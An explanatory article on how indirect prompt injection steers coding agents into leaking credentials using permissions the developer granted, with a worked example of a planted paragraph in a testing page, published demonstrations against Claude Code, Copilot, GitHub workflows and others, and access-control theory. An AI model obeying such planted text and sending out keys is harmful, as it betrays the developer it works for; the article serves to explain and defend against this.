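# How injected instructions make coding agents misuse legitimate permissions

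## What a coding agent can do and whose text it reads

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, runs commands and edits code, and it looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The agent usually acts with the permissions of the developer who started it, but other people write much of what it reads. An outsider who can place text where the agent will read it may therefore be able to steer what it does on the developer's machine. For example, the agent could leak passwords or keys while taking only actions that the developer had allowed.

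### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It also keeps no memory between calls, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* (2026), so another program has to resend the whole conversation each time. In a coding agent, that program is the harness, which is ordinary software around the model. The harness opens the conversation with a system prompt, standing instructions that users do not normally see, and lists the tools available to the model. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a tool's name and its arguments (for example, "read" and a file path), the harness extracts the call and runs the tool.

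*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle. On each pass, the model either answers the user or requests a tool call. The harness runs any requested call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the introductory document most projects have. The model first requests a shell command that prints the file, and the harness adds the README's text to the prompt as a new item. The earlier prompt remains unchanged at the start of the new one. Everything the model receives on a given pass is its context, which grows with each file opened and each command run until the harness replaces it with a summary to save space. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

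Anthropic traces a four-turn session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn, the model runs the test suite, and the output shows three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the last, it calls no tool and reports that it has finished. The model chose every file and command after the developer's one-sentence request.

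The model proposes tool calls, and the harness runs or refuses them. According to course slides from UT Austin (2026), nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Reading, writing and executing

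*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts everything a coding agent does to the outside world into three kinds of effect. Read and Write apply to files, and Exec means running a shell command, as a developer would in a terminal. Pi, the open-source agent used in the paper's experiments, covers all three with only four tools: one that reads files, two that change them and one that runs commands.

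Exec is by far the broadest of the three. A command can print a file or overwrite one, so the ability to run any command includes the ability to read and write. Commands can also do things that file tools cannot, and Bouras and colleagues list reaching the network, rewriting a project's version history and installing packages, all with the user's privileges. A command's name doesn't reveal everything that will happen when it runs. The Python test runner pytest, for instance, imports the project's own modules, so permission to run the tests is also permission to run whatever code those modules contain. Removing command execution would take away most of this reach, but the agent could then no longer run a test suite to check its own repair.

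Vendors therefore keep the tool and put conditions on its use. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks the user before it edits a file or runs most commands. A built-in set of read-only commands, including the standard tools for printing and searching files, runs without a prompt. In Auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. Users can also write rules that allow or deny particular tools and commands, and the harness enforces them regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

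### Running as the user

An operating system generally uses the account a program runs under to determine whether the program can open a file. An agent that a developer starts on a laptop runs under the developer's account, and so do the commands it launches. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the result: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Developers' accounts tend to hold credentials worth stealing. A typical home directory contains SSH keys, which log the user in to other machines, and configuration files with credentials for cloud services such as AWS or the code-hosting site GitHub. Other credentials are stored in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program when it starts. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Claude Code has no file restrictions configured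 by default, and that a shell command can reach authentication keys or protected university data on the same computer.

Projects have their own secrets, often stored in a plain text file named `.env`. Each line contains the name and value of one setting, and the application loads these settings when it starts. The values commonly include database passwords and the keys that identify the application to paid services. By convention, developers leave the file out of the shared copy of the project, but each keeps a private version on their own machine, in the project folder next to the source code.

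By default in Manual mode, Claude Code's file-reading tool needs the user's approval to open a file outside the folder where the session began, but not inside it. It can therefore read a `.env` file in the project without a prompt unless the developer has written a rule against it. The rule takes one line, as egghead's *Protect Secrets from Being Read by Claude Code* shows. The harness enforces the folder boundary only with a prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the account can.

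A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on what commands can reach. Anthropic ships Claude Code with its sandbox off. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox by default on a local machine, where commands have no network access and can write only within the project. Many developers relax such limits because installing a package or fetching current documentation requires network access.

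### Trusted and untrusted text

The agent's context mixes text from people with very different levels of authority. Bouras and colleagues classify this text as trusted or untrusted by its origin. In a session that a developer starts, they trust the developer's request, the system prompt that the developer configured, and the developer's private settings. They treat everything from the project folder or a command's output as untrusted. Web pages and issues, the entries in a project's bug tracker, should also count as untrusted because strangers can write them.

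| Untrusted source | Who can usually write it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| README and other documents | Anyone whose contribution the project accepts | The agent opens the file during a task |
| Agent instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` | The same contributors | The harness loads it automatically |
| Skill file, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job | Contributors, or strangers who publish skills online | The harness loads it when the agent uses the skill |
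| Comments in source code | Contributors, and authors of outside packages | The agent reads the code around them |
| Command output | Whoever wrote the program or the data it prints | The harness adds it after each command |
| Web pages and issues | Nearly anyone | The agent fetches or searches for them |

Bouras and colleagues treat everything in a repository, the shared folder of code and documents that makes up a project, as untrusted because any contributor can change it, although most of it is honest work by the developer and colleagues. This strict rule partly conflicts with how people use these tools. Anthropic presents `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code's own instruction file, as the place for conventions that the agent should know in every session, and Claude Code can read a repository's `AGENTS.md` instead. A developer working alone has good reason to trust such a file, but in a project with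 many contributors it contains instructions from all of them, and the harness supplies it to the model again with every request.

Skill files raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because developers download them from strangers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from the largest public registries, which found critical security issues in 13.4% of them. These issues include credential theft and backdoor installation as well as hidden instructions. Liu and colleagues add that publishing a skill requires a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. They also describe a case in the coding tool Windsurf where a hidden instruction was in a filename that the harness copied into the prompt.

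### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the text, for example by telling a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the writer hides the text in material that the model reads while working for someone else, and needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats this data as an instruction.

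The attacks on coding agents discussed here are indirect. The attacker writes a sentence in a document, an issue or a code comment and waits for somebody's agent to read it. The victim is the developer using that agent, who has asked for nothing improper. According to Liu and colleagues, the sentence need not contain program code or look hostile, and neutral wording that resembles an ordinary project requirement can be enough. If a chatbot follows planted text, its user can read and reject the bad answer, but a coding agent may already have run a command.

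### An attack without a software vulnerability

A software vulnerability, in the usual sense, is a flaw that lets someone do what the system was meant to forbid. Liu and colleagues list more than a dozen in coding agents that have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. In Claude Code, a malicious configuration file could once run code before the user saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Versions of Cursor before 2.3 let certain shell commands bypass the user's list of approved commands, even when that list was empty. In both cases the program failed to apply a rule its designers had set, and a corrected version can enforce it.

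Prompt injection can exploit such a flaw. In GitHub Copilot, instructions hidden in source files could lead the agent to change a settings file so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. But an injection can also work when every rule is enforced. If the developer has allowed the agent to read the project's files and use the network, the rules permit both steps when the agent reads a secret and sends it out. The harness and the operating system have both applied their settings correctly, so the vendor has no faulty check to repair.

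Some writers use "vulnerability" more broadly. David C calls prompt injection itself a class of vulnerability, arguing that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, and Liu and colleagues call it an architectural flaw. Both descriptions are fair, since something in the system does fail to do what its user needs. But David C also doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness, and prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a program with its own authority that others can talk into misusing it. Installing every security update fixes the flaws in the CVE catalogue but does not prevent a developer's agent from being misused through prompt injection.

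### A failing test

Suppose a developer maintains the software for a small online shop. The project folder holds the source code, its tests, and a `.env` file with the database password and the key for the shop's payment provider. It also holds `docs/testing.md`, a page on how to set up and run the tests. The project accepts contributions from the public, and a week ago the developer skimmed and accepted a stranger's revision of that page.

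One test in the checkout module fails, so the developer opens a coding agent in the project folder on their laptop, under their usual account. The agent may read and edit any file in the project and run commands. Those commands may use the network, because the work requires downloading packages and consulting online documentation. The developer has never written a rule about `.env`. All the software is up to date.

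The developer asks the agent to fix the failing test. The model proposes running the test suite, the harness runs it, and the output shows an order total that is wrong by one cent. The model then proposes reading the test file and the code that computes the total. Neither file specifies which currency settings the test expects, but a comment in the test file points to the testing page, so the model proposes reading `docs/testing.md`. The harness confirms that the file is inside the project, opens it and adds its full text to the context, after the developer's request, the test output and the two source files.

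## How permitted actions add up to a data leak

The stranger added a paragraph to the genuine setup instructions in `docs/testing.md`. It describes sending the project's settings to an outside web address as a normal part of preparing the tests, and it is now in the agent's context. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its job, the database password and the payment key can reach the stranger in four steps, all of which the agent already has permission to take.

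### From the testing page to an outside server

The first step, getting the planted text into the context, was complete as soon as the harness opened the page. The agent used its permission to read project files, which it needs for almost any task, and it had a good reason to open this one because a comment in the failing test pointed to it. The stranger did nothing at that moment and has never had access to the laptop. The developer's own software carries out the remaining steps.

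Next, the model proposes reading `.env`. The file is in the project folder, so the same read permission covers it. An agent looking for the cause of a one-cent error might open it even without an attacker's instructions, because the test depends on currency settings and applications often load such settings from `.env`. Once the harness returns the contents, the password and the payment key are part of the context. They also go to the company that runs the model, because the harness sends the whole conversation with each request. The developer has accepted that this happens with every file an agent reads through a hosted model, but has not agreed to share the keys with anyone else.

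In the third step, the agent puts the keys into a form it can send. This may need no further permission, because the model writes the arguments of its tool calls as text and can copy anything from its context into them. For example, it can put the keys in a web address or the body of a message. It can also use its permission to run commands by having a short program convert the file. Developers often need the same kind of work done, such as when a program that looks up an exchange rate has to build a web address containing the names of the two currencies.

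Finally, the agent sends a request to the stranger's server, using the network access that the developer allowed for packages and documentation. Fetching a web page also sends data, because the computer has to send the server the page's address. The server can record the full address, including any text the model put there, such as a password, even if it returns nothing.

The agent can then correct the rounding error and report that the tests pass, so the developer gets the repair they asked for. The leak may take only one or two tool calls, since a single shell command can read a file, convert it and send it. When one command does all three, the keys never enter the model's context.

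### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination of abilities that lets an attacker steal data in this way. An agent is at risk if it has all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data.

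The leak from the shop would fail if any one of them were missing. Without network access, the agent could read the planted paragraph and the `.env` file but could not send the keys. If the project folder held no secrets, the agent could follow the planted instructions but would have nothing valuable to send. If the developer had written everything the agent read, no outsider could have told it to send the keys, though it might still leak them by mistake.

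An agent that doesn't meet Willison's test for data theft can still do other kinds of harm. With no access to secrets or the network, it could still follow instructions in a stranger's text to delete the project's files. An agent can also leak data without making a network request itself. If it is confined to the project folder, it could add a line to the shop's code that sends the keys when the developer later runs the shop on a connected machine.

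Ordinary coding work tends to supply all three conditions. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving a model tools. A coding agent has to read source code to repair it, and in many companies that code is itself confidential, so there is still something to steal even if the passwords are stored elsewhere. Untrusted text arrives in documentation, outside packages and bug reports. The agent can send data out through routine steps such as downloading a package, looking up an error message, uploading finished code or replying to an issue.

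Not every task needs all three. Fixing the developer's one-cent error, for example, probably doesn't require internet access if the project's packages are already installed. But developers usually set permissions for a whole session or for all their work, and some other task will need internet access.

Running a coding agent in the cloud changes which private data it can reach. Codex Cloud runs on OpenAI's servers, away from the files on a developer's laptop, but companies can connect it to their internal networks through Tailscale, a tool for linking machines securely. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, quotes Tailscale's warning that by default Codex could reach "nearly everything" on such a network. Tailscale advises customers to give the agent its own identity and access rules so that it does not inherit the access of the person who set up the connection.

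### Leaks from real products

Researchers have demonstrated leaks from several widely used products. The cases differ mainly in where the attacker put the injected instructions and how the data got out.

| Case | Where the attacker put the text | What could leak | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fixed June 2025 | Code or other outside material | Keys and other data on the developer's machine | Lookups of internet names |
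| CamoLeak, fixed August 2025 | Hidden comments on GitHub | Secrets and source code from private repositories | Requests for images |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Titles and comments on GitHub | A repository's keys and access tokens | Comments and logs on GitHub |
| GitLost, July 2026 | An issue in a public repository | Contents of private repositories | A public comment |
| Copilot CLI, October 2026 | A web page | A file of passwords and keys | A transfer to an outside server |

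In the Claude Code case, data left through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up a server's numerical address from its name. A lookup can reach a machine controlled by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns a name can read any text included in the lookup. *Claude Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how text in untrusted code could lead the agent to use DNS lookups to leak API keys, which `.env` files often hold.

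INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the leak to an overly broad list of commands that Claude Code could run without asking the user. The agent could read a file and then send its contents over the network without confirmation. Commands that perform lookups may have seemed safe because they change nothing on the computer. Anthropic fixed the problem in early June 2025, and installations that update automatically received the fix.

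The case has an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The flaw was that the rule itself permitted too much, not that the program failed to apply it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) analyses 11 attacks on AI agents and identifies the security principles each one violated. For the Claude Code leak, it lists least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires, and secure information flow, which concerns where secret data may go. It lists the same two for a leak of secrets from Devin and an attack on Cursor, both also coding agents.

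In the Comment and Control attack, the attacker sent instructions to coding agents through GitHub and the agents published the stolen data there, so the attacker did not need to run a server. The name refers to the "command and control" channel through which attackers direct hijacked machines. The attack targeted agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically in response to events in a repository. A project can use it, for instance, to have an agent review every pull request (a proposed code change). Outsiders can write pull requests and issues, and the job that reads them may hold the project's credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of the researcher's account, reports that the method worked on three of the most widely deployed agents on the service.

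One of the three was Claude Code Security Review, which checks code for security problems. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could write a pull request title that made the agent run commands and extract credentials. The agent then revealed them in a security finding or in the job's log. The tool exists to post findings, so its owner could not stop it from posting them without making it much less useful. Blocking every outside server except GitHub would not have prevented the leak either. The researchers also used crafted issue comments to obtain a full API key from Gemini CLI Action, an agent for routine coding tasks. The third target was GitHub's own Copilot agent.

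In GitLost, the agent could read far more than the repository where the attacker wrote. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project's maintainers describe an automated job in Markdown, a simple text format, and have an AI agent carry it out. GitHub converts these descriptions into jobs for GitHub Actions, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Levi's *GitLost* explains how the security company Noma used an issue in a public repository to obtain data from the same organisation's private repositories, without needing any credentials from that organisation. Cross's *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (2026) adds that the agents had read access across the whole organisation and posted the confidential data as public comments.

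An agent that answers public issues might use private code to check whether a reported bug also affects an internal product. Most issues would not require this, but this workflow always had access. Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the way the workflow was set up. The setup explains how much data the agent could expose, since the agent could reach private repositories only because the workflow had permission to read them. A better configuration would have limited what the agent could leak, but it would not have prevented the issue from steering the agent.

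The Copilot CLI demonstration is most like the shop example, because this agent runs in a terminal on the developer's own machine. In a test that Heaton recounts, researchers at the security company Adversa AI put the agent in autopilot mode, where it does not ask for approval, and had it read a single web page containing hidden instructions. Their server received the contents of `.env.prod`, a file where many projects keep the passwords and keys for their live systems, 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

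One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused it. Heaton does not give the number of attempts, so the 50% figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the same product can leak a file in one session but not in another. According to Adversa, users who leave the choice of model on automatic do not see which one they get, so they may not know which result to expect. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

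### What a software flaw adds

CamoLeak combined prompt injection with a flaw in web security. It affected Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub that answers developers' questions. The assistant could read the user's private repositories. It also read comments that GitHub does not display, which an attacker could use to place instructions in another user's context. This met two of Willison's three conditions. The assistant's ability to send data out was much more limited than that of an agent that can run network commands, because its answers appeared only in the user's browser.

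Omer Mayraz, the researcher who found CamoLeak, first used a link to leak data. According to SecurityWeek, the hidden instructions made Copilot find private data, encode it and add it to a web address in its answer. The data reached the attacker only if the user clicked the link. An image would not need a click, because browsers request images automatically when they display a page. But GitHub's content security policy, which restricts where the browser may load material from, blocked images from servers outside GitHub.

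The flaw was in GitHub's system for showing outside images safely. GitHub fetches these images through its own relay, Camo, so that the browser never contacts the outside server. Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, Mayraz's account, explains that GitHub's infrastructure offered a way around the policy, so secrets and source code could leave silently. Mayraz rated the problem 9.6 on the standard 10-point severity scale. GitHub turned off all images in Copilot Chat in response. MintMCP, a software vendor, dates the fix to 14 August 2025, almost two months before the public disclosure.

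With the bypass, the victim no longer had to click a link and only had to ask Copilot a question. Turning off images closed this automatic route, but it does not alone keep hidden text out of the assistant's context or reduce its access to private code. Copilot could still include a harmful link in an answer unless GitHub blocked that another way. An attack on the shop developer's agent needs no such bypass, because the developer has already allowed the agent's commands to use the network.

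GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes an attack on the Copilot agent in the VS Code editor that involved both a permitted action and a flaw. The user asked what an issue contained, and the agent fetched it. The issue's text led the agent to send out a file containing an access token. A flawed check on web addresses helped the outgoing request get through. Correcting the check blocks that route, but the agent still has to read issues to answer questions about them.

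### Demonstrations and known thefts

All the leaks described above are researchers' demonstrations. They show that the products could leak data under the conditions tested, but not how often attackers have stolen data this way. For GitLost, Cross reports no confirmed exploitation outside the research.

A theft like this could easily go unnoticed. In the shop example, the agent's log would show that it read a project file and made a web request, as it does in many normal sessions. The developer might not learn of the theft until someone misused the payment key, and would then have little reason to suspect a page about testing.

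Attackers also steal developers' credentials without prompt injection. Heaton describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, in npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the worm had infected more than 400 packages. It steals cloud keys and the secrets that developers use to release software. It also changes settings, including those of a coding agent, so that it runs again when a developer opens a project or starts the agent. The worm is ordinary malicious code and does not depend on a model following injected instructions, so its thefts are not evidence that prompt injection has succeeded against real victims.

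Suspicious instructions for coding agents also appear on the public web. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42 reported 531 website domains that served the same file, according to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*. The file looks like a skill for making continuous backups and includes safety warnings, but it tells an agent to upload the project's entire recorded history to an unfamiliar server. Developers upload code this way every day, usually with a single command, so an agent with permission to do the same could leak the history in very few steps.

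Such an upload from the shop would probably miss the `.env` file, since developers normally leave it out of the recorded history. But it would include any password that someone had saved in that history by mistake, even if they later deleted it, because the history keeps old versions of files. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded network address, 521 were in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting company, which suggests a single operator. Unit 42 has not connected to the server that would receive the code, and it does not know whether any agent has followed the instructions.

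## Why access checks approve the harmful action

The harness and the operating system on the developer's laptop approve every step of the leak because an access check decides only whether a user may perform an operation on a resource. The stranger's paragraph in `docs/testing.md` changes none of the three.

### What an access check sees

Textbooks often present access rules as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for someone who can make requests, each column for a resource such as a file, and each cell lists the operations that the requester may perform on that resource. In an example from *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), Alice can write to a file that Bob cannot use at all. To check a request, the system looks for the operation in the cell for that requester and resource.

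Most systems use one row per user account. A row could in theory stand for a single running program, but administrators cannot keep rules up to date for programs that start and stop all the time. Miller and colleagues knew of no system based on lists of permitted users that distinguished individual running programs. On the developer's laptop, the coding agent therefore shares a row with the text editor and nearly everything else the developer runs.

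The access check receives the same information whether the agent reads `.env` to look up the currency settings for the failing test or to follow the instruction in the stranger's paragraph.

| | Reading `.env` to repair the test | Reading `.env` for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The developer's account | The developer's account |
| Which resource | `.env` in the project folder | `.env` in the project folder |
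| Which operation | Read | Read |
| What happens next | The agent compares the currency settings with the test | The agent sends the keys to an outside server |

The check runs before the agent has done anything with the contents, so the difference in the last row cannot affect it. The check is a function *f*(*s*, *r*, *o*) of the requester *s*, the resource *r* and the operation *o*, and it returns either "allow" or "refuse". Both reads supply the same three values, so *f* must give the same answer, and the developer can only allow both or refuse both. Refusing both makes sense in a project where the agent never needs the file, but here the agent would have to repair the test without seeing its currency settings.

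The harness has more information than the operating system because it holds the whole conversation. But its allow and deny rules are based on the tool and its arguments, which are also identical for the two reads. A classifier model like the one in Claude Code's Auto mode can judge whether an action seems appropriate. Unlike a fixed access rule, which always treats the same action the same way, the classifier can misjudge an action.

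Checking more often would not help either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists "complete mediation" among the established principles of secure design. Under this principle, every request must pass through a reference monitor, the component that permits or rejects requests according to the rules. This stops a program from bypassing the check, but the shop's agent submits every request to the check and gets permission each time.

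### Permitted actions and needed actions

A coding agent can finish a user's task only if the system permits every action the task needs. An access check tests whether a proposed action is permitted, but it cannot test whether the task needs that action, because nobody has written down which actions the task needs.

A is usually much larger than N. For example, the developer's account can open the SSH keys in the home directory, although fixing a rounding error doesn't require them. If injected text leads the agent to read those keys, the action is in A but outside N, and the developer could have removed the permission without affecting the fix. Much of what leaked in GitLost also came from reads outside N, because the agent could read private repositories unrelated to most public issues.

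Injected text can also make the agent misuse an action that the task needs. Suppose the repair requires the currency settings in `.env` and a page of online documentation, and the developer grants only those permissions, so that A equals N. The agent could still fetch a web page with the wrong arguments, by writing the payment key into the address. It could also open `.env` at the wrong time, after it has finished comparing the currency settings and is writing something that outsiders will read.

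The order of actions can matter even when each one is harmless by itself. For example, the shop's project might have a command that publishes the test log so that contributors can see the results, and the task may well require the agent to run it. If an earlier command has printed the project's settings into the log, publishing the log also publishes the keys in those settings.

How much misuse falls inside N depends partly on how finely one describes an action. If "use the network" is one action, writing a key into a web address misuses an action in N. If each request with its full address is a separate action, that request falls outside N, and a check with a list of approved addresses could refuse it. But finer descriptions do not capture the order of actions. The command that publishes the log has the same name and arguments before and after the settings appear in the log, and a set of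 permitted actions contains no record of what has already happened.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies similar distinctions to the Claude Code leak through DNS lookups. The agent may not have needed every shell command, permission to run commands with any arguments, or the same access throughout its work.

Writing a better list requires knowing N in advance, which is harder for a coding agent than for an ordinary program. An Android app has a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose permissions to match and show them to the user at installation. A coding agent receives its task in ordinary language and learns the details as it works. The request "Fix the failing test" does not mention `docs/testing.md`. The agent learned from a comment in the test file that it needed that page, where it found the stranger's paragraph. That paragraph is in effect a false claim that N includes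 sending the settings to an outside address.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Programs misused legitimate permissions on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a statistics file in SYSX, the system directory where the compiler was stored, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that directory.

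The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

Hardy found no simple fix. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Refusing all of SYSX would have blocked people entitled to write there, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated job.

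The compiler was a "deputy" because it acted for others, and it was confused because it could not distinguish between its two sources of authority. It was supposed to write statistics with Tymshare's permission and debugging output with the customer's, but it had no way to specify which permission the operating system should use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of the two. If the compiler selected the customer's permission, a request to open the billing file would fail. This fixed the original problem, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some of that authority covered things other than files.

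### How capabilities fix the compiler

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a building with no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. On Unix, a program requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. A coding agent on a laptop has ambient authority over almost everything its user can open, so it can read `.env` just by naming it.

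A capability combines the name of a resource and the right to use it in one unforgeable reference. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the destination instead of its name. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it and cannot offer it as a destination, so the compiler does not need to inspect any names.

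In the original incident, the customer chose the file, but it was opened with Tymshare's permission. Capabilities remove this mismatch by requiring whoever chooses the file to also provide the right to use it. According to Miller and colleagues, this common form of the problem then "simply cannot occur".

A program that uses capabilities can still be confused, for example if it holds several and tries each one until something works. To stay safe, it has to keep track of what each capability is for and use it only for that purpose. One suggestion is to think of this as a label that the program attaches to each capability when it receives it.

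### A deputy that chooses its own targets

The leak from the shop involves the same mismatch of authority as the one at Tymshare. The stranger can name `.env` but has no right to read it, and the agent opens it with the developer's permission. Part of the remedy also applies here. If the agent held capabilities only for the files and services its task required, it could not read the SSH keys even if a paragraph in the testing page mentioned them.

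The rest of the remedy depended on the compiler's code. Its programmers had decided in advance that statistics would go to one file and debugging output to another, and nothing a customer typed could change that. In a coding agent, the model, rather than the programmers, decides what to read and what to send, and it does so after reading everything in its context, including the injected instructions.

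Suppose the developer also wants the agent to report its repair in the project's public bug tracker. The agent receives one capability to read `.env`, another to edit the checkout module and a third to post one comment. In the planted paragraph, the stranger claims that a proper report includes the project's settings, without needing to name a file. The agent selects the first capability to read the keys in `.env` and the third to publish them in the comment. It has used only rights that the developer deliberately gave it.

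Labels would offer only weak protection against this. The harness could label the capability for `.env` as intended for checking currency settings, but the model would receive that label as text in the same context as the stranger's instructions. Tymshare's system call would have the same problem. The model would have to specify whose authority it was using, and if it had treated the stranger's paragraph as part of the developer's task, it would specify the developer's.

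David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, uses this difference as the main basis for calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers can fix a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce the risk with a language model. The argument relies on a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, and has no comparable division between instructions and data.

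David C concludes that designers should assume an attacker who can reach the model may be able to use every tool it has, and should limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

The argument is a reasoned prediction about current models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to keep instructions and data apart. Neither work proves that a reliable model is impossible. But even if a much better model rarely followed an attacker's text, the access check would still approve any action in A when it did.

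David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that opens an email from a stranger would lose access to any tool the stranger was not allowed to use. The system would enforce the change, so the model would not have to declare whose authority it was using.

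The rule suits an assistant that sorts email better than a coding agent. A stranger wrote part of the shop's testing page, so the agent would lose the right to edit the checkout module when it read that page, before it had repaired anything. If the developer treated the whole repository as untrusted, as Bouras and colleagues do, the agent would lose that right when it opened its first file.

### Checks that ask why or when

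Purpose-based access control also checks the reason for a request, so it can treat two requests differently even when the requester, resource and operation are the same. Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li developed a version for databases in 2005 to protect personal information. An administrator labels each kind of data with its allowed purposes, and every request has a purpose too. A shop could then let an employee read a customer's address to deliver a parcel but not to send marketing.

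The employee can tell the system the purpose, or the system can infer it from the program in use, assuming that the delivery program always reads addresses for deliveries. That inference doesn't work well for a coding agent, which is the same program whatever its task. Asking the model for its purpose doesn't help much either. It would probably describe both reads of `.env` as preparation for the tests, because the stranger's paragraph presents the upload that way.

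A purpose check for the shop would have to determine whose objective the read served by tracing the model's proposal back to the text that caused it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is difficult because the model processes trusted and untrusted text together as one stream, so the system cannot easily establish where an instruction came from. A web browser can more easily identify where a page's scripts came from, because it usually loads each one from an explicit address.

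Usage control, which Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu set out in the early 2000s, lets a system keep checking after it has granted access and lets past use change what the system allows next. For example, an online film rental might permit three viewings within two days. Each viewing reduces the number left, and access ends after two days.

In the shop, such a rule could allow network requests until the agent reads `.env` and require the developer's approval for every request after that. It would apply regardless of why the agent had opened the file. It could also detect the dangerous order of actions in the published log example, as long as the system had identified the log as containing the settings.

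Tracking where sensitive data goes is difficult. When the agent runs the test suite, the application may load `.env` even though the command does not mention the file. The system would have to detect that read and follow the contents into logs, copies and the model's context. A rule that treated every read as if it had exposed a secret would be simpler, but it would also interrupt legitimate work, such as looking up the documentation for a currency setting the agent had just found.

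### Whether a leak counts as a vulnerability

Some vendors reject reports of such leaks, saying the user chose to trust the content. GitHub gave this reason for declining Adversa AI's report on Copilot CLI, according to Heaton.

Microsoft gave a similar answer about Copilot Chat in VS Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how instructions in a file's name could lead the assistant to send data out, though not on every attempt. Microsoft replied on 3 October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability and that the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. That feature asks users whether they trust a folder before VS Code enables functions that might run the folder's code. Tenable reproduced the attack later that month and reported that there would be no fix.

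Anthropic has taken the same position on a related problem. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes configuration files that make a coding agent start other programs when a developer opens a project, without any injected text. Anthropic considered this problem outside its threat model, the set of attacks it aims to prevent, reasoning that a user who agrees to trust a folder has consented to its whole configuration.

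The vendors reasonably argue that they cannot stop an agent from reading project files without making it useless for programming, and that a rule that allows an agent to read files and use the network is working as written when the agent does both. Developers also want agents to follow many of the instructions in a project. Asking the user which folders to trust leaves the decision to the person most likely to know where the files came from.

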